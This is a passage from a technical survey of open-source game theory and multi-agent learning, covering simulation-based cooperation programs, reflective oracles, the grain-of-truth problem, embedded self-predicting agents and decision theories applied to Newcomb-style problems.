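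| 1/3 | 3 | 2.33 | 0.67 |

If the deadline allows 100 nested runs and ε is 0.1, a chain is too long with probability 0.9^100, or about 3 in 100,000. If ε is 0.01, the probability is 37 per cent.

ε also has an upper limit, because an opponent does better by defecting against a program that cooperates too readily. Oesterheld gives a limit of 2/3 for a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a lone defector gets 4. The following calculation, which is not Oesterheld's, shows that the limit is lower with the payoff of 5 used here.

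Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability q each time it runs against Oesterheld's program. That program copies a separate run of the opponent, so it cooperates with probability c = ε + (1 − ε)q. The opponent's expected payoff is

3qc + 5(1 − q)c + (1 − q)(1 − c).

If the opponent always cooperates, it gets 3. Its payoff is a quadratic function of q that curves downwards, and the slope at q = 1 is 1 − 3ε. So always cooperating is the opponent's best choice exactly when ε is at most 1/3.

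Above this limit, an opponent can gain by defecting occasionally, but always defecting helps it only once ε exceeds 1/2. With ε = 0.4, an opponent that cooperates five times in six gets about 3.02, while one that always defects gets 2.6.

Filan objected that long chains waste computation, since the two programs mostly call each other without gaining any information. Oesterheld agreed, but suggested that a clever compiler could detect the pattern and work out the result without making all the calls. That would be a limited use of proof to speed up a simulation.

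### Compatibility and exploitation

Players who write their programs independently may choose different methods. Oesterheld showed in 2022 that his program, FairBot and the variant by Critch, Dennis and Russell all cooperate with one another, but the copy-checking program cooperates with none of them. The variant, for example, looks for a proof that its own cooperation implies the other program's cooperation. This proof is easy to find for Oesterheld's program, which either cooperates outright or copies its opponent's action.

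These three compatible programs also cooperate with a program that always cooperates, although defecting would earn them 5 instead of 3. Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to avoid this. It cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other program cooperates with it and a second proof that the other program defects against an unconditional defector.

Oesterheld's program cooperates with unconditional defectors with probability ε, so it can fail the second test. His version of PrudentBot only requires the other program to defect against them with probability at least θ. The two programs cooperate if θ is at most 1 − ε. If θ is 0.95 and ε is 0.1, PrudentBot defects.

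Oesterheld told Filan that it isn't obvious how bad it is to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator. A player might choose at random between submitting such a program and submitting one that checks how its opponent treats unconditional cooperators. An opponent that exploits unconditional cooperators would lose the cooperation of the program that checks. Filan replied that most things in the world aren't strategic, and an agent that treated a water bottle as a possible partner would do badly.

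Programmers have tried some of these ideas in tournaments. According to *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026), analysing the opponent's code proved so fragile in a 2013 tournament that the top programs ignored it. A later tournament gave entrants a built-in way to simulate their opponents. This suggests that, for hand-written programs, running an opponent's code is more practical than analysing it, but the tournaments provide little evidence about agents that could learn to analyse code over thousands of games.

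### More than two players

Oesterheld's original method doesn't extend easily to three players. If each program runs both of the others with probability 1 − ε, every run starts 2 − 2ε new runs on average. With ε = 0.1, that is 1.8, so the tenth level of nested runs has an average of about 357 runs, and the process may never end.

Simulating only one of the other players, chosen at random, limits the number of simulations but can make it unclear who is to blame for a defection. Suppose the first player sees the second defect in a simulation. The second player may have defected for its own benefit or to punish the third for defecting in a deeper simulation, so the first player doesn't know which of them to punish.

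Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers between 0 and 1. Each program counts the numbers before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, the program acts immediately. Otherwise, it runs every program, including itself, on shortened versions of the sequence, which give them lower counts. The simulations must therefore end, and the program can respond to a whole history of moves by all players.

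With shared random numbers, these programs can sustain any feasible payoffs that give every player strictly more than it would get under punishment. Cooper and colleagues prove that without shared random numbers, programs based on simulation can't achieve all the payoffs in Tennenholtz's theorem, but leave open exactly which payoffs such programs can achieve.

The method can also take a lot of computation. If each program repeats a simulation each time it needs the result, a direct count from the algorithm gives (n + 1)^T runs per program in a game with n players, including the program's own run. With three players and T = 9, the average for ε = 0.1, this is 262,144 runs. Storing the results would reduce it to 27 simulations, one for each of the three programs at each of the nine earlier steps.

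### A game that stops at random

In the 2019 discussion, Kosoy suggested a game in which programs don't need to finish. Each program receives the other's code and must always have a current answer, which it can change as it computes. The game stops with probability ε at every step, and when it stops, the players' current answers become their moves. Her copying program starts with "cooperate" and simulates the other program. Once the simulation produces answers, the copying program keeps changing its own answer to match them.

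Kosoy noted that the game resembles a repeated game with discounting and stated that copying is an equilibrium if ε is small enough. She didn't give a proof or a value for ε. The calculations below give both for the payoffs used here, then test what happens when simulation is slow.

If steps are numbered from 0, the game stops at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^t. Let u₀, u₁, u₂ and so on be the payoffs a player would get from the answers at each step. Its expected payoff is

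ε × (u₀ + (1 − ε)u₁ + (1 − ε)²u₂ + …).

This is the discounted value defined in the first section, with γ = 1 − ε. A player in Kosoy's game receives a payoff only once, but its expected payoff is the same as for playing every step of a repeated game with that discount.

Suppose first that a copying program is always one step behind. Its next answer depends only on the opponent's current one, so there are only two patterns of defection to check. An opponent that always defects gets 5 at the first step and 1 afterwards, which is worth 5 − 4γ. This is no better than 3 if γ is at least 1/2. An opponent that alternates between defecting and cooperating gets 5 and 0 in turn, which is worth 5/(1 + γ). This is no better than 3 if γ is at least 2/3.

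Copying is therefore an equilibrium when ε is at most 1/3. The same limit applies to Oesterheld's program, which also responds only to the previous move in the chain.

However, simulating a program usually takes longer than running it. Suppose it takes twice as long, so that a copying program needs 2s steps to find out what its opponent answers at step s. The opponent can cooperate until step s and defect from then on. It gets 3 per step before step s, then 5 until step 2s, and 1 after that. If x = (1 − ε)^s is the probability that the game reaches step s, the opponent's expected payoff is

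3(1 − x) + 5(x − x²) + x² = 3 + 2x − 4x².

This is more than 3 whenever x is below 1/2, with a maximum of 3.25 at x = 1/4. With ε = 0.01, the opponent should start defecting at about step 138, because the copying program won't respond until step 276. Making ε smaller doesn't help, since the opponent can wait longer. Copying is therefore not an equilibrium for any ε if simulation is slower by a factor of two.

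A harsher punishment wouldn't help either, because a player can always guarantee itself a payoff of 1 by defecting. A different stopping rule would help only if the game's average length were infinite, because this kind of defection is unprofitable only if the chance of reaching step 2s is at least half the chance of reaching step s, however large s is.

The equilibrium survives a fixed delay if the delay is short enough. When a copying program is always d steps behind, the game splits into d separate copying games, each with a discount of (1 − ε)^d. Copying is an equilibrium if (1 − ε)^d is at least 2/3. With ε = 0.01, this allows a delay of up to 40 steps.

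Kosoy also considered limiting programs to a constant amount of memory, apart from oracle access to the other program. An oracle that supplied the other program's answers as they appeared would keep the delay fixed. A TRL agent could instead use its free time to look for a faster program equivalent to its opponent. If the faster program made up for the slowdown, the agent would detect a defection in time to respond.

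### Joint simulation

Another way to avoid the delay is to have an outside device run the simulation for both players. Kovarik, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games*, study such a device, which simulates the agents playing each other and shows both of them the result before they choose.

A single simulation doesn't produce cooperation. If the simulated agents can't observe a simulation themselves, the real agents can tell that they are real as soon as they see one. Neither real agent can then influence what the other has already seen, so both defect.

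Kovarik and colleagues therefore let the simulated agents use the device too. Each time, the device runs a further simulation with probability p and otherwise makes the agents choose immediately. Agents see the results of all the simulations below them but can't tell whether they are in a simulation themselves. Only the real agents' choices affect the payoffs.

With p = 0.99, an agent about to choose should assign only a 1 per cent probability to being real. Defecting benefits it directly only if it is real. In the other 99 per cent of cases, the agents above will see the defection and can respond to it.

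Kovarik and colleagues prove that this game is strategically equivalent to an infinitely repeated game with discount p. The deepest simulation corresponds to the first round and the real choice to the last. As part of the proof, they show that players' expected payoffs are the same whether they are rewarded only for a randomly determined last round or for every round with discounting. Kosoy's game matches a repeated game for the same reason.

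Known results about repeated games therefore carry over. Suppose both agents cooperate until they see a defection and defect from then on. With the payoffs used here, this is an equilibrium if p is at least 1/2, because an agent that defects gets 5 − 4p. Always defecting is also an equilibrium, and so are some unfair arrangements, such as one in which one agent must let the other exploit it every tenth round.

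A known limit on the number of simulations removes this cooperation. If the device always runs 100 simulations, agents that see all 100 know they are real and defect. Agents that see 99 know that the agents above them will defect whatever happens, so they defect too. The same reasoning applies at every level down to the deepest simulation. Kovarik and colleagues show that this version is equivalent to playing the game a fixed number of times, which in the Prisoner's Dilemma leads to defection in every round.

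A visible clock can cause a similar problem. A program that has ten seconds to decide in the real game, but less time whenever another program simulates it, can check the clock, cooperate in simulations and defect in the real game. To prevent this, the simulating program would have to show it a false clock, or the rules would have to make the real deadline as unpredictable as the simulated one.

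## Agents that learn about each other at the same time

Most of the programs in the previous section had fixed code. A learner is harder to predict because its next move depends on what it has concluded so far, including about the player trying to predict it. Two Bayesian learners are guaranteed to learn to predict each other only if each one's hypotheses include the other's strategy, but the strategies such learners choose tend not to be among the other's hypotheses.

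### When the best response isn't on the list

In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer gave a small example in which the lists work. Two players repeat the Prisoner's Dilemma forever. A grim strategy cooperates until some fixed round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. Each player's list contains one grim strategy for every round and one that never defects first.

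A player who expects the other to defect soon does best to defect slightly earlier. Once either player has defected, each expects only defection from the other and defects too. Both responses are grim strategies, so the players' best responses are always on the list, whatever their priors. The two players either cooperate forever or eventually both defect forever.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that the example fails if the list also includes Tit for Tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Tit for Tat responds like the copying program in the previous section, so the same values apply. At γ = 0.5, always cooperating and always defecting are both worth 3, while alternating between defecting and cooperating is worth about 3.33. A player who is almost certain of facing Tit for Tat will therefore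 alternate, which is neither a grim strategy nor Tit for Tat.

No prior can give every possible strategy a positive probability, because there are uncountably many. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a class of strategies that is small enough for a prior to give each one a positive probability, is large enough to be interesting, and contains the best responses of players who use that prior.

### What a grain of truth guarantees

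Kalai and Lehrer proved that a grain of truth is enough for convergence in an infinitely repeated game if each player knows its own payoffs, sees every move, and plays a best response to its beliefs about the others' strategies. A grain of truth means that these beliefs give positive probability to the strategies the others actually follow. For every ε above zero, there is a time after which the players behave almost exactly as they would in an ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game, in which no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. The players don't need to know each other's payoffs or assume that the others are rational.

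The bound on prediction loss from the first section explains much of this. If a player assigns positive prior probability to the other player's true strategy, its predictions can't stay wrong, and a best response to nearly correct predictions is nearly a best response to that strategy.

The theorem does not say which equilibrium the players reach. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting forever is an equilibrium as well.

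### Two impossibility results

Later work suggested that players could rarely meet the condition. John Nachbar's results of 1997 and 2005 apply to games such as matching pennies, in which two players each show heads or tails. One player wins a point if the pennies match, and the other wins a point if they differ. The results don't cover the Prisoner's Dilemma, where one action is always better within a round. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, summarise them as four properties that no class of strategies can have together:

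- **Learnability.** Each player learns to predict the other's moves.
- **Symmetry.** If the class contains a strategy, it also contains simple variations, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.
- **Purity.** For every strategy in the class that randomises, the class also contains a deterministic strategy whose every move the randomising one makes with probability above some fixed ε.
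- **Consistency.** Each player always has a nearly best response in the class.

A rough version of the argument shows how purity creates the conflict. Suppose the player who wants to match follows a strategy S. By purity, the class contains a deterministic strategy D such that S makes D's move with probability above ε in every round. By symmetry, the class also contains the opponent that always shows the opposite of D's move. Against this opponent, S loses each round with probability above ε. But because the opponent is deterministic and in the class, the player learns to predict it and should then win almost every round, so S is not a nearly best response.

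Dean Foster and Peyton Young's 2001 result depends on a different assumption, that the payoffs include small random amounts drawn from a continuous distribution. In matching pennies, the only equilibrium is for both players to randomise, but a rational player randomises only if heads and tails have exactly equal expected payoffs. If the matching player gets a bonus of 0.01 for showing heads, it is indifferent only when it believes that the other will show heads with probability exactly 0.495. When the bonus is a random real number, the chance that a player's belief exactly equals the required value is zero. The players therefore don't randomise, and two deterministic players can't both predict each other and play rationally, because one of them would exploit the other.

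### An oracle that answers questions about itself

Both results leave open a class in which some strategies randomise and exact ties occur. In *Reflective Oracles* (2015), Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano found a device that makes such a class possible. They wanted players to be able to treat their opponents as an ordinary part of the environment, but two programs that run each other never finish. An oracle that decides whether ordinary programs halt doesn't help, because it can't in general answer questions about programs that use it.

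A reflective oracle answers questions about programs that may flip coins and may consult the same oracle. A question consists of a program M and a number p, and asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p. For a program that always finishes and outputs 0 or 1, the rules are:

- if the probability is above p, the oracle answers 1;
- if it is below p, the oracle answers 0;
- if it is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, or choose between them at random.

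The last rule handles programs that contradict the oracle's answers. Suppose M queries the oracle on whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs the opposite of the answer. If the oracle answers 1 with probability x, M outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 1/2, M would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, making x equal to 1. If x were above 1/2, M would output 1 less than half the time, so x would have to be 0. Only x = 1/2 is consistent, because M then outputs 1 exactly half the time and the oracle may randomise.

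If M instead uses a threshold of 0.7, the same reasoning gives x = 0.3. Logical induction handles a sentence about its own price similarly, letting the price settle where neither buying nor selling is profitable.

An agent with two actions can ask the oracle which has the higher expected payoff, and take that one. In matching pennies, the player who wants to match in effect asks whether the other shows heads with probability above 1/2. The other player asks whether the matching player shows heads with probability below 1/2. If either player showed one side more than half the time, the oracle would give their opponent a definite answer, and the player favouring that side would then have to switch. The only consistent solution is for both to show heads half the time, with the oracle supplying the randomness.

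Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these agents always play a Nash equilibrium, and that every Nash equilibrium of the game corresponds to some reflective oracle. Each agent evaluates its own actions while holding the others' choices fixed, so in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma both defect, even if they are copies of each other.

### A class that contains its own best responses

Leike and colleagues extended this idea from single decisions to learning. They defined a class containing every strategy that a program can follow if it can flip coins and consult one fixed reflective oracle. The class includes all computable strategies. Such a program can also compute a best response to a mixture of strategies in the class, so the best response is in the class too.

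Programs that never finish would normally be a problem for such a mixture, because they leave part of the probability unassigned. The oracle assigns the missing part consistently, so every program on the list yields a proper strategy.

Nachbar's result does not apply to the class because the class violates purity. One of its strategies queries the oracle in round t about whether the t-th program is more likely to show heads, and then shows the opposite. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list of programs, and in the round matching its position, this strategy is certain to show the opposite side. No deterministic strategy in the class can therefore match it in every round.

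Foster and Young's argument fails because the setting doesn't allow arbitrary real numbers as payoffs. It also fails because the oracle's choices for unfinished programs influence the players' beliefs and can make the values of two actions exactly equal.

Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of the 2016 paper's three authors, say that the paper did not formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem fully correctly, and they supply one. In a known repeated game with computable payoffs, Bayesian players whose beliefs cover the whole class satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition, so they come to play almost as in an ε-Nash equilibrium. In repeated matching pennies, players who care only about the near future end up showing each side about half the time, although a Bayesian player does not have to randomise.

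### Learning the game as well as the opponent

The guarantee for Bayesian players fails if they don't know what game they are playing. Leike and colleagues again use matching pennies as their example. The matching player repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and the other always shows heads. The matching player wins two thirds of the rounds, though either player could win every round by changing its strategy. Neither does, because under its prior, any deviation would almost certainly reduce its reward to zero forever. Players who knew the rules couldn't believe this, since flipping a coin wins half the rounds on average against any opponent.

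Thompson sampling avoids the problem by exploring more. The agent draws one environment at random from its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that environment, updates its beliefs and draws again. Because the draw is random, the agent sometimes follows the best policy for an environment it considers unlikely, which a Bayesian agent might never do. It keeps each policy long enough to cover most of the discounted future, and the share it covers grows over time. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, half of the future's weight lies in the next 69 steps and 99 per cent in the next 459.

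If all the players use Thompson sampling over the class of environments that programs with the oracle can generate, the probability that each is following an ε-best response approaches 1. This holds for every computable game, even if the players don't know at first that other players exist.

*Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that two Thompson samplers needn't learn to cooperate in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. The outcome depends on their priors and on chance. Pairs of bounded inductive agents can also settle on either cooperation or defection, and which one they will reach remains an open question.

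The standard of success also leaves out lost opportunities, because it compares an agent's expected reward from now on with the best it could still achieve. Suppose a Thompson sampler defects once to explore, and its opponent is a grim player, which responds to any defection by defecting forever. The best available reward is then 1 per round. Once the agent settles on defecting, it counts as optimal, although it could have earned 3 per round by never defecting. Regret, as defined in the first section, would include that loss.

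### Oracles for agents with a deadline

No program can compute a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues proved that at least one is limit-computable. This means a program can keep revising its guess for each of the oracle's answers until it settles on the correct one, though there is no general way to tell when it has settled. A simpler example is the question of whether a given program ever halts. One can guess "no" while running it and change to "yes" if it stops. The guess is wrong for only a finite time, but a "no" might still change as long as the program is running.

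At stage k, the construction searches for answers to the first k questions. Each answer is a probability that is a multiple of 1/2^k, and together the answers must pass a consistency check in which each program runs for at most k steps. If the answers chosen so far can't be extended, the construction goes back and changes them. At stage ten there are more than 10^30 possible tables of answers.

This gives an agent with ten seconds to compute a guess but no bound on the error. A TRL agent could run the search on its envelope, but the convergence theorems would not establish how well it would play at any deadline. They show that agents can predict each other without contradiction, and that ideal learners could achieve this.

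The players must also share one oracle. Suppose two drivers meet on a narrow road, and each must choose a side. Both keeping left and both keeping right are equilibria, and each corresponds to a different oracle. If the drivers use different oracles but each assumes they share one, they will crash. Wyeth and colleagues find a common oracle hard to justify in the real world, although they speculate that the assumption might suit members of one culture or the parts of a single mind.

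### Agents that predict their own actions

In the theories so far, a player predicts everyone except itself. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues describe agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. These agents have beliefs about whole universes, each containing both the agent and its environment. The self-predicting version of AIXI in the first section lost realizability. Meulemans and colleagues avoid this by using reflective oracles to include universes that contain such agents in the hypothesis class.

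When an agent predicts its own actions together with everything else, its action can be evidence about other agents. If two agents run similar code, learning that one cooperates raises the probability that the other does. The agent follows evidential decision theory, which means it chooses the action with the best expected outcome given that it takes that action.

Two agents can have reason to cooperate in a single round of the Prisoner's Dilemma if they are similar enough. Suppose an agent believes that the other will make the same choice as it does with probability s, whichever choice that is. The expected payoff is then 3s for cooperating and 5(1 − s) + s, or 5 − 4s, for defecting. Cooperating is better if s is above 5/7, or about 71 per cent. This holds for an exact copy, which has s = 1, but an agent whose choice is unrelated gives no reason to cooperate.

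Meulemans and colleagues argue that agents that prefer simple explanations will expect such similarity. Suppose that describing an agent takes 1,000 bits. Describing two unrelated agents of this size takes 2,000 bits, while describing two copies might take 1,020, because the second can reuse the first description. Solomonoff's prior then favours a universe with two copies by a factor of 2^980 before the agent has seen any evidence. Meulemans and colleagues prove that under this kind of prior, an agent's policy and its environment always share some information, but the amount may be far too small to reach the 71 per cent.

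The paper defines two kinds of equilibrium. In a subjective embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is a best response to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how its choices relate to those of others. An embedded equilibrium also accounts for the actual similarities between agents, which makes it the counterpart of a Nash equilibrium. The main theorem shows that agents with a grain of truth eventually play an approximate subjective embedded equilibrium.

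This is a weak form of stability, because the beliefs only have to be right about what actually happens. Two agents with unrelated code could cooperate forever because each believes that if it defected, the other would defect in the same round. They could also defect forever because each believes that the other would defect regardless. Neither pair ever tests its beliefs, so both patterns can be subjective embedded equilibria, and the theorem allows cooperation but doesn't imply it.

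### Experiments with learning opponents

In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk, Meulemans and colleagues (2026) tested whether neural networks that learn about each other come to cooperate. The networks played games of 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, both players got 1 if they both cooperated and 0 if they both defected. If only one defected, it got 2 and the other got −1.

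Each learner played half its games against another learner and half against simple fixed strategies. A fixed strategy consists of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round, all drawn at random. A learner was not told which kind of opponent it faced and had to work this out from the moves so far in the game, using its network's memory.

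The experiments used two learning methods. Advantage actor-critic is a standard method that adjusts a policy directly towards higher reward. Predictive policy improvement, which Weis and colleagues introduced, trains a network to predict observations, rewards and actions, including the agent's own. Before each move, the agent uses the network to simulate the next 15 rounds and shifts its predicted action slightly towards the choices that turn out better in the simulations. Training starts with 200,000 recorded games between random fixed strategies and continues through 30 phases of playing and retraining.

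Learners of both kinds converged to cooperation across ten random starts when they played against the mixed set of opponents. They converged to defection if they played only against other learners. They also did so if they received a description of each fixed opponent's strategy, or a label showing that the opponent was a learner.

Weis and colleagues explain this through extortion, in which a player cooperates just often enough that its opponent does best by always cooperating. Suppose a player cooperates with probability 0.6 after its opponent cooperates and always defects after its opponent defects. An opponent that always cooperates gets 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2 per round, more than the 0 it would get by always defecting. The extorting player gets 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 2 = 1.4, but extortion works only against an opponent that adapts.

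To check the explanation, they trained the agents in separate steps.

| Training | Predictive method | Actor-critic method |
|---|---|---|
| An agent plays only fixed strategies | It learns to adapt to each opponent within a game | The same |
| A new agent plays the first one, which no longer learns between games | The new agent exploits it and gets about 0.9 | The new agent gets about 1.25 |
| Two exploiting agents play each other | They move to cooperation | They move towards cooperation, but some pairs later collapse into defection |

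In the last step, each agent pushes the other to cooperate more, both within a game and across training. The mixed set of opponents seems to combine all three steps. Playing fixed opponents rewards adapting during the game, adapting makes a learner open to extortion, and two learners that extort each other end up cooperating. An agent that already knows what it is playing against has no need to adapt, so the process never starts. More information about the opponent led to more cooperation in the experiments by Duclaux and colleagues, but that information described how the opponent would respond, whereas the label for a learner here gave no information about its policy.

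The predictive agent took the larger share of the rewards, but its reward of 0.9 was slightly lower than the 1 that each player gets from mutual cooperation.

The experiments support this account of how cooperation arises more than they support the theory of embedded agents. Actor-critic learners also cooperated, although they don't predict their own actions, so self-prediction isn't necessary for the result. Weis and colleagues do link the predictive method to the theory by proving that if it settles at a point where every agent's predictions are perfect, the outcome is consistent with a subjective embedded equilibrium. They assume that an agent expects the lowest possible reward forever after any action it never takes. Such beliefs can support defection as easily as cooperation, so neither outcome would be evidence against the theorem.

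The game has a fixed length of 100 rounds, and players who know this should defect throughout, like the agents in the previous section that know the number of simulations. Weis and colleagues chose this length to save computation and consider it long enough for such small networks to behave as if the game were infinite. The cooperation they found may therefore depend on the learners' limitations, and a stronger learner might discover that defecting in the last round earns more reward.

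### Leaving part of the opponent open

An incomplete hypothesis about an opponent doesn't have to specify the opponent's full strategy, so an agent that uses one needs neither a class closed under best responses nor a shared oracle. One such hypothesis is that the other player never defects first. Tit for Tat satisfies it, and so might a learner too complex for the agent to model. If γ is at least 1/2, the hypothesis has a maximin value of 3, because a player who defects gets 5 once and, in the worst case, 1 in every later round.

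The agent gives up whatever it could have gained from a better model. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, it could get 5 per round instead of 3 against a player who always cooperates. If it knows nothing about the other player, it can guarantee itself only 1 per round, the game's maximin value. In matching pennies, it can guarantee an average of 1/2 by flipping a coin, which is also its equilibrium payoff. Ignorance of the other player lowers the agent's payoff mainly in games where both players could gain by cooperating.

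Traps can also make it impossible to learn safely which hypothesis is true. Suppose the agent believes its opponent either always cooperates or is a grim player that never defects first. The two opponents behave identically until the agent defects. If the agent never defects, it gets 2 less per round than it could against the unconditional cooperator. If it defects early, it loses about 2 per round against the grim player. As in the earlier example of a trap, no policy does well in both cases, so these two hypotheses don't form a learnable class. A Thompson sampler passes the test used for it here only because that test doesn't count reward that the agent's earlier actions have put out of reach.

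In the regret bounds for incomplete hypotheses, the opponent is part of the environment and the regret is measured on one agent's reward. The bounds don't establish whether two agents of this kind would come to satisfy useful hypotheses about each other. Two agents that cooperate from the start can each learn to rely on the true hypothesis that the other never defects first, but two that start by defecting can learn with equal justification that the other always defects.

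## Physical causality and logical causality

In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, two copies of a program always make the same choice, even if they run in separate buildings with no connection between them. Decision theorists disagree about whether a copy should treat the other's choice as depending on its own. The disagreement matters for a TRL agent, which observes the outputs of programs as well as the world.

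Physical causality is the way an action affects later events through processes in the world. Researchers usually represent it with a causal graph, which has a node for each variable and an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. To model an intervention, they set one variable to a chosen value, remove the arrows leading into it, and recalculate everything that depends on it. For example, warming a room raises the reading on its thermometer, but pushing the needle up by hand does not warm the room. The temperature causes the reading and not the reverse, although the two normally rise and fall together.

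An intervention in a causal model may be one that nobody could carry out. Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield point out in *A Resource-Aware Structural Causal Semantics for Feasibility Analysis of Counterfactuals* that standard models let variables take arbitrary values, while procedures and permissions restrict what real agents can do. Icard, in *From Programs to Causal Models*, extends interventions to programs by treating a program as a simulation with variables. Setting a variable in one run of a program doesn't change what the program outputs when it runs elsewhere.

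Logical causality is the dependence of events on a computation's output, wherever and whenever something runs or predicts that computation. Two calculators made in different countries both show 56,088 when someone enters 123 × 456, though no signal passes between them. A graph can represent this with a node for the product and an arrow from it to each display. For two copies of an agent, the node is the output of their shared program, and both copies' choices depend on it.

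### Three decision theories

Causal decision theory evaluates an action by intervening on it in the physical graph. In the twin Prisoner's Dilemma, the intervention leaves the other twin's choice unchanged, so defecting always has the higher payoff. In Newcomb's problem, suppose the second box is full with probability p. Taking only that box is worth 1,000,000p dollars and taking both is worth 1,000,000p + 1,000, so the theory recommends taking both whatever p is.

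Evidential decision theory, which the self-predicting agents in the previous section follow, treats the action as evidence about everything else, so an agent that follows it cooperates with its twin. If Omega is right with probability a whichever choice the player makes, the expected value of taking one box is 1,000,000a and that of taking both is 1,001,000 − 1,000,000a. Evidential decision theory therefore favors one box when a is above 0.5005, which requires a predictor only slightly better than chance.

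Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed in 2017, evaluates the possible outputs of the agent's decision procedure. If the procedure outputs "cooperate", both twins cooperate. If it outputs "one box", Omega's model of the player outputs the same, and the box is full. The theory therefore agrees with evidential decision theory in both problems.

The theories disagree about the smoking lesion, a standard thought experiment. A lesion makes people more likely to smoke and also causes cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. Suppose smoking is worth $1,000 to someone and cancer costs them $1,000,000. Of those who smoke, 60 per cent have the lesion, compared with 20 per cent of those who don't, and everyone with the lesion gets cancer. Under evidential decision theory, the expected loss is $599,000 for smoking and $200,000 for not smoking, so the theory recommends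 not smoking. But neither smoking nor the output of a person's decision procedure causes the lesion, so the other two theories recommend smoking.

| | Causal | Evidential | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What it varies** | The physical action | The evidence that the action provides | The output of the decision procedure |
| **Twin Prisoner's Dilemma** | Defect | Cooperate | Cooperate |
| **Newcomb's problem** | Both boxes | One box | One box |
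| **Smoking lesion** | Smoke | Don't smoke | Smoke |

How Omega makes its prediction can change what causal decision theory recommends. Suppose Omega simulates the player, as Kosoy described on AXRP. A player who can't tell whether they are the simulated one may be able to cause the real box to be full. If they care about the real player's money and believe they are simulated with probability q, taking one box has an expected gain of 1,000,000q dollars and an expected cost of 1,000(1 − q) dollars. Causal decision theory then recommends taking one box if q is above 1/1001.

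Functional decision theory is clearest for exact copies of an agent. As *Embedded Agency* notes, an agent's logical control over merely similar agents should presumably decrease as they become less similar, but it is unclear how this would work. Suppose Omega predicts choices by reading faces and is right 60 per cent of the time. That accuracy is enough to apply evidential decision theory, but applying functional decision theory also requires knowing which computation, if any, links the face to the choice.

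### Two orders for an agent with a computer

Suppose Omega ran a program Q yesterday to predict a TRL agent's choice, and filled the boxes accordingly. The agent runs Q on its envelope at noon today and chooses at one o'clock. In physical time, Omega's prediction comes first, then the agent's run of Q, then the choice. But Q predicts by analysing the agent's program, so its output depends on what that program will output, and the choice comes before the prediction in terms of computation.

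The agent's history doesn't show this difference. It lists the output of Q at noon just as it might list a temperature reading from noon. The agent can safely treat the temperature as independent of what it does an hour later, but it can't safely do the same for the output of Q.

*In Strategic Time, Open-Source Games Are Loopy* explains that game theorists call two moves simultaneous when neither player knows the other's move, even if the players move at different times. Programs that read each other's code complicate this definition, because each can try to make its move depend on the other's.

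*Logical Time* (Demski, 2018) uses the term "logical time" for the order of dependence between computations. For example, a chess player considers moving a bishop, works out that the move would lead to a loss, and leaves the bishop where it is. The imagined game never takes place, but the real move depends on its result, so the real game is later in logical time.

Demski concludes that "in logical time, all games are iterated games". An agent can predict what will happen in an unfamiliar game by working through similar games that are small enough to examine, including the same game when the players have less time to think. These smaller games serve as earlier rounds, so the agent can use a strategy for repeated games, such as Tit for Tat, in a game it plays only once.

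For example, a program with ten seconds could work out what its opponent would do if both had nine seconds, and copy that move. In the nine-second version it would copy the opponent's eight-second move, and so on down to one second, where it would cooperate. Two such programs cooperate with every time limit. But an opponent could cooperate in all the shorter versions and defect in the ten-second one, the same weakness a visible clock created for simulated programs.

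Demski offers logical time as an aid to intuition and does not want it formally defined except as part of a theory of logical causality. The recursive simulations that Kovarik and colleagues studied show that the claim can be exact in a particular game. In general, the claim doesn't guarantee cooperation, because repeated games also have equilibria in which players almost always defect. The agents may also learn from different smaller games, and someone replying to Demski asked when agents would have an incentive to choose compatible games.

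Predicting another agent means trying to be later than it in logical time, which is not always an advantage. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each wants the other to swerve. If one driver goes straight without making any prediction, and the other correctly predicts this, the one who predicted has to swerve and loses.

### Agent simulates predictor

The same disadvantage arises in a version of Newcomb's problem called "agent simulates predictor", in which the agent has much more computing power than Omega and can work out exactly what Omega predicted.

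1. The agent computes the prediction and treats it as settled.
2. If Omega predicted one box, the second box is full. Taking it alone pays $1,000,000 and taking both pays $1,001,000, so the agent takes both.
3. If Omega predicted both boxes, the second box is empty. Taking it alone pays nothing and taking both pays $1,000, so the agent takes both.
4. Omega can't run the agent to the end, but steps 2 and 3 are easy to follow. It predicts that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the second one empty.

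The agent gets $1,000. A simpler agent would get $1,000,000 if it could not compute the prediction and Omega could see that it would take one box.

A TRL agent makes the same mistake if it treats the output of Q as an ordinary observation. In the earlier reconstruction of TRL, Murphy picks the table of program outputs after seeing the agent's policy. Suppose the agent's hypothesis is that the second box is full exactly when Q outputs "one box", and the hypothesis leaves Q's output open. If the agent always takes one box, Murphy chooses a table in which Q outputs "both", and the agent gets nothing. If it always takes both, it gets at least $1,000. Taking both boxes is therefore the policy with the highest worst-case payoff. The hypothesis correctly links Q to the box, but it also needs to link Q to the agent's policy.

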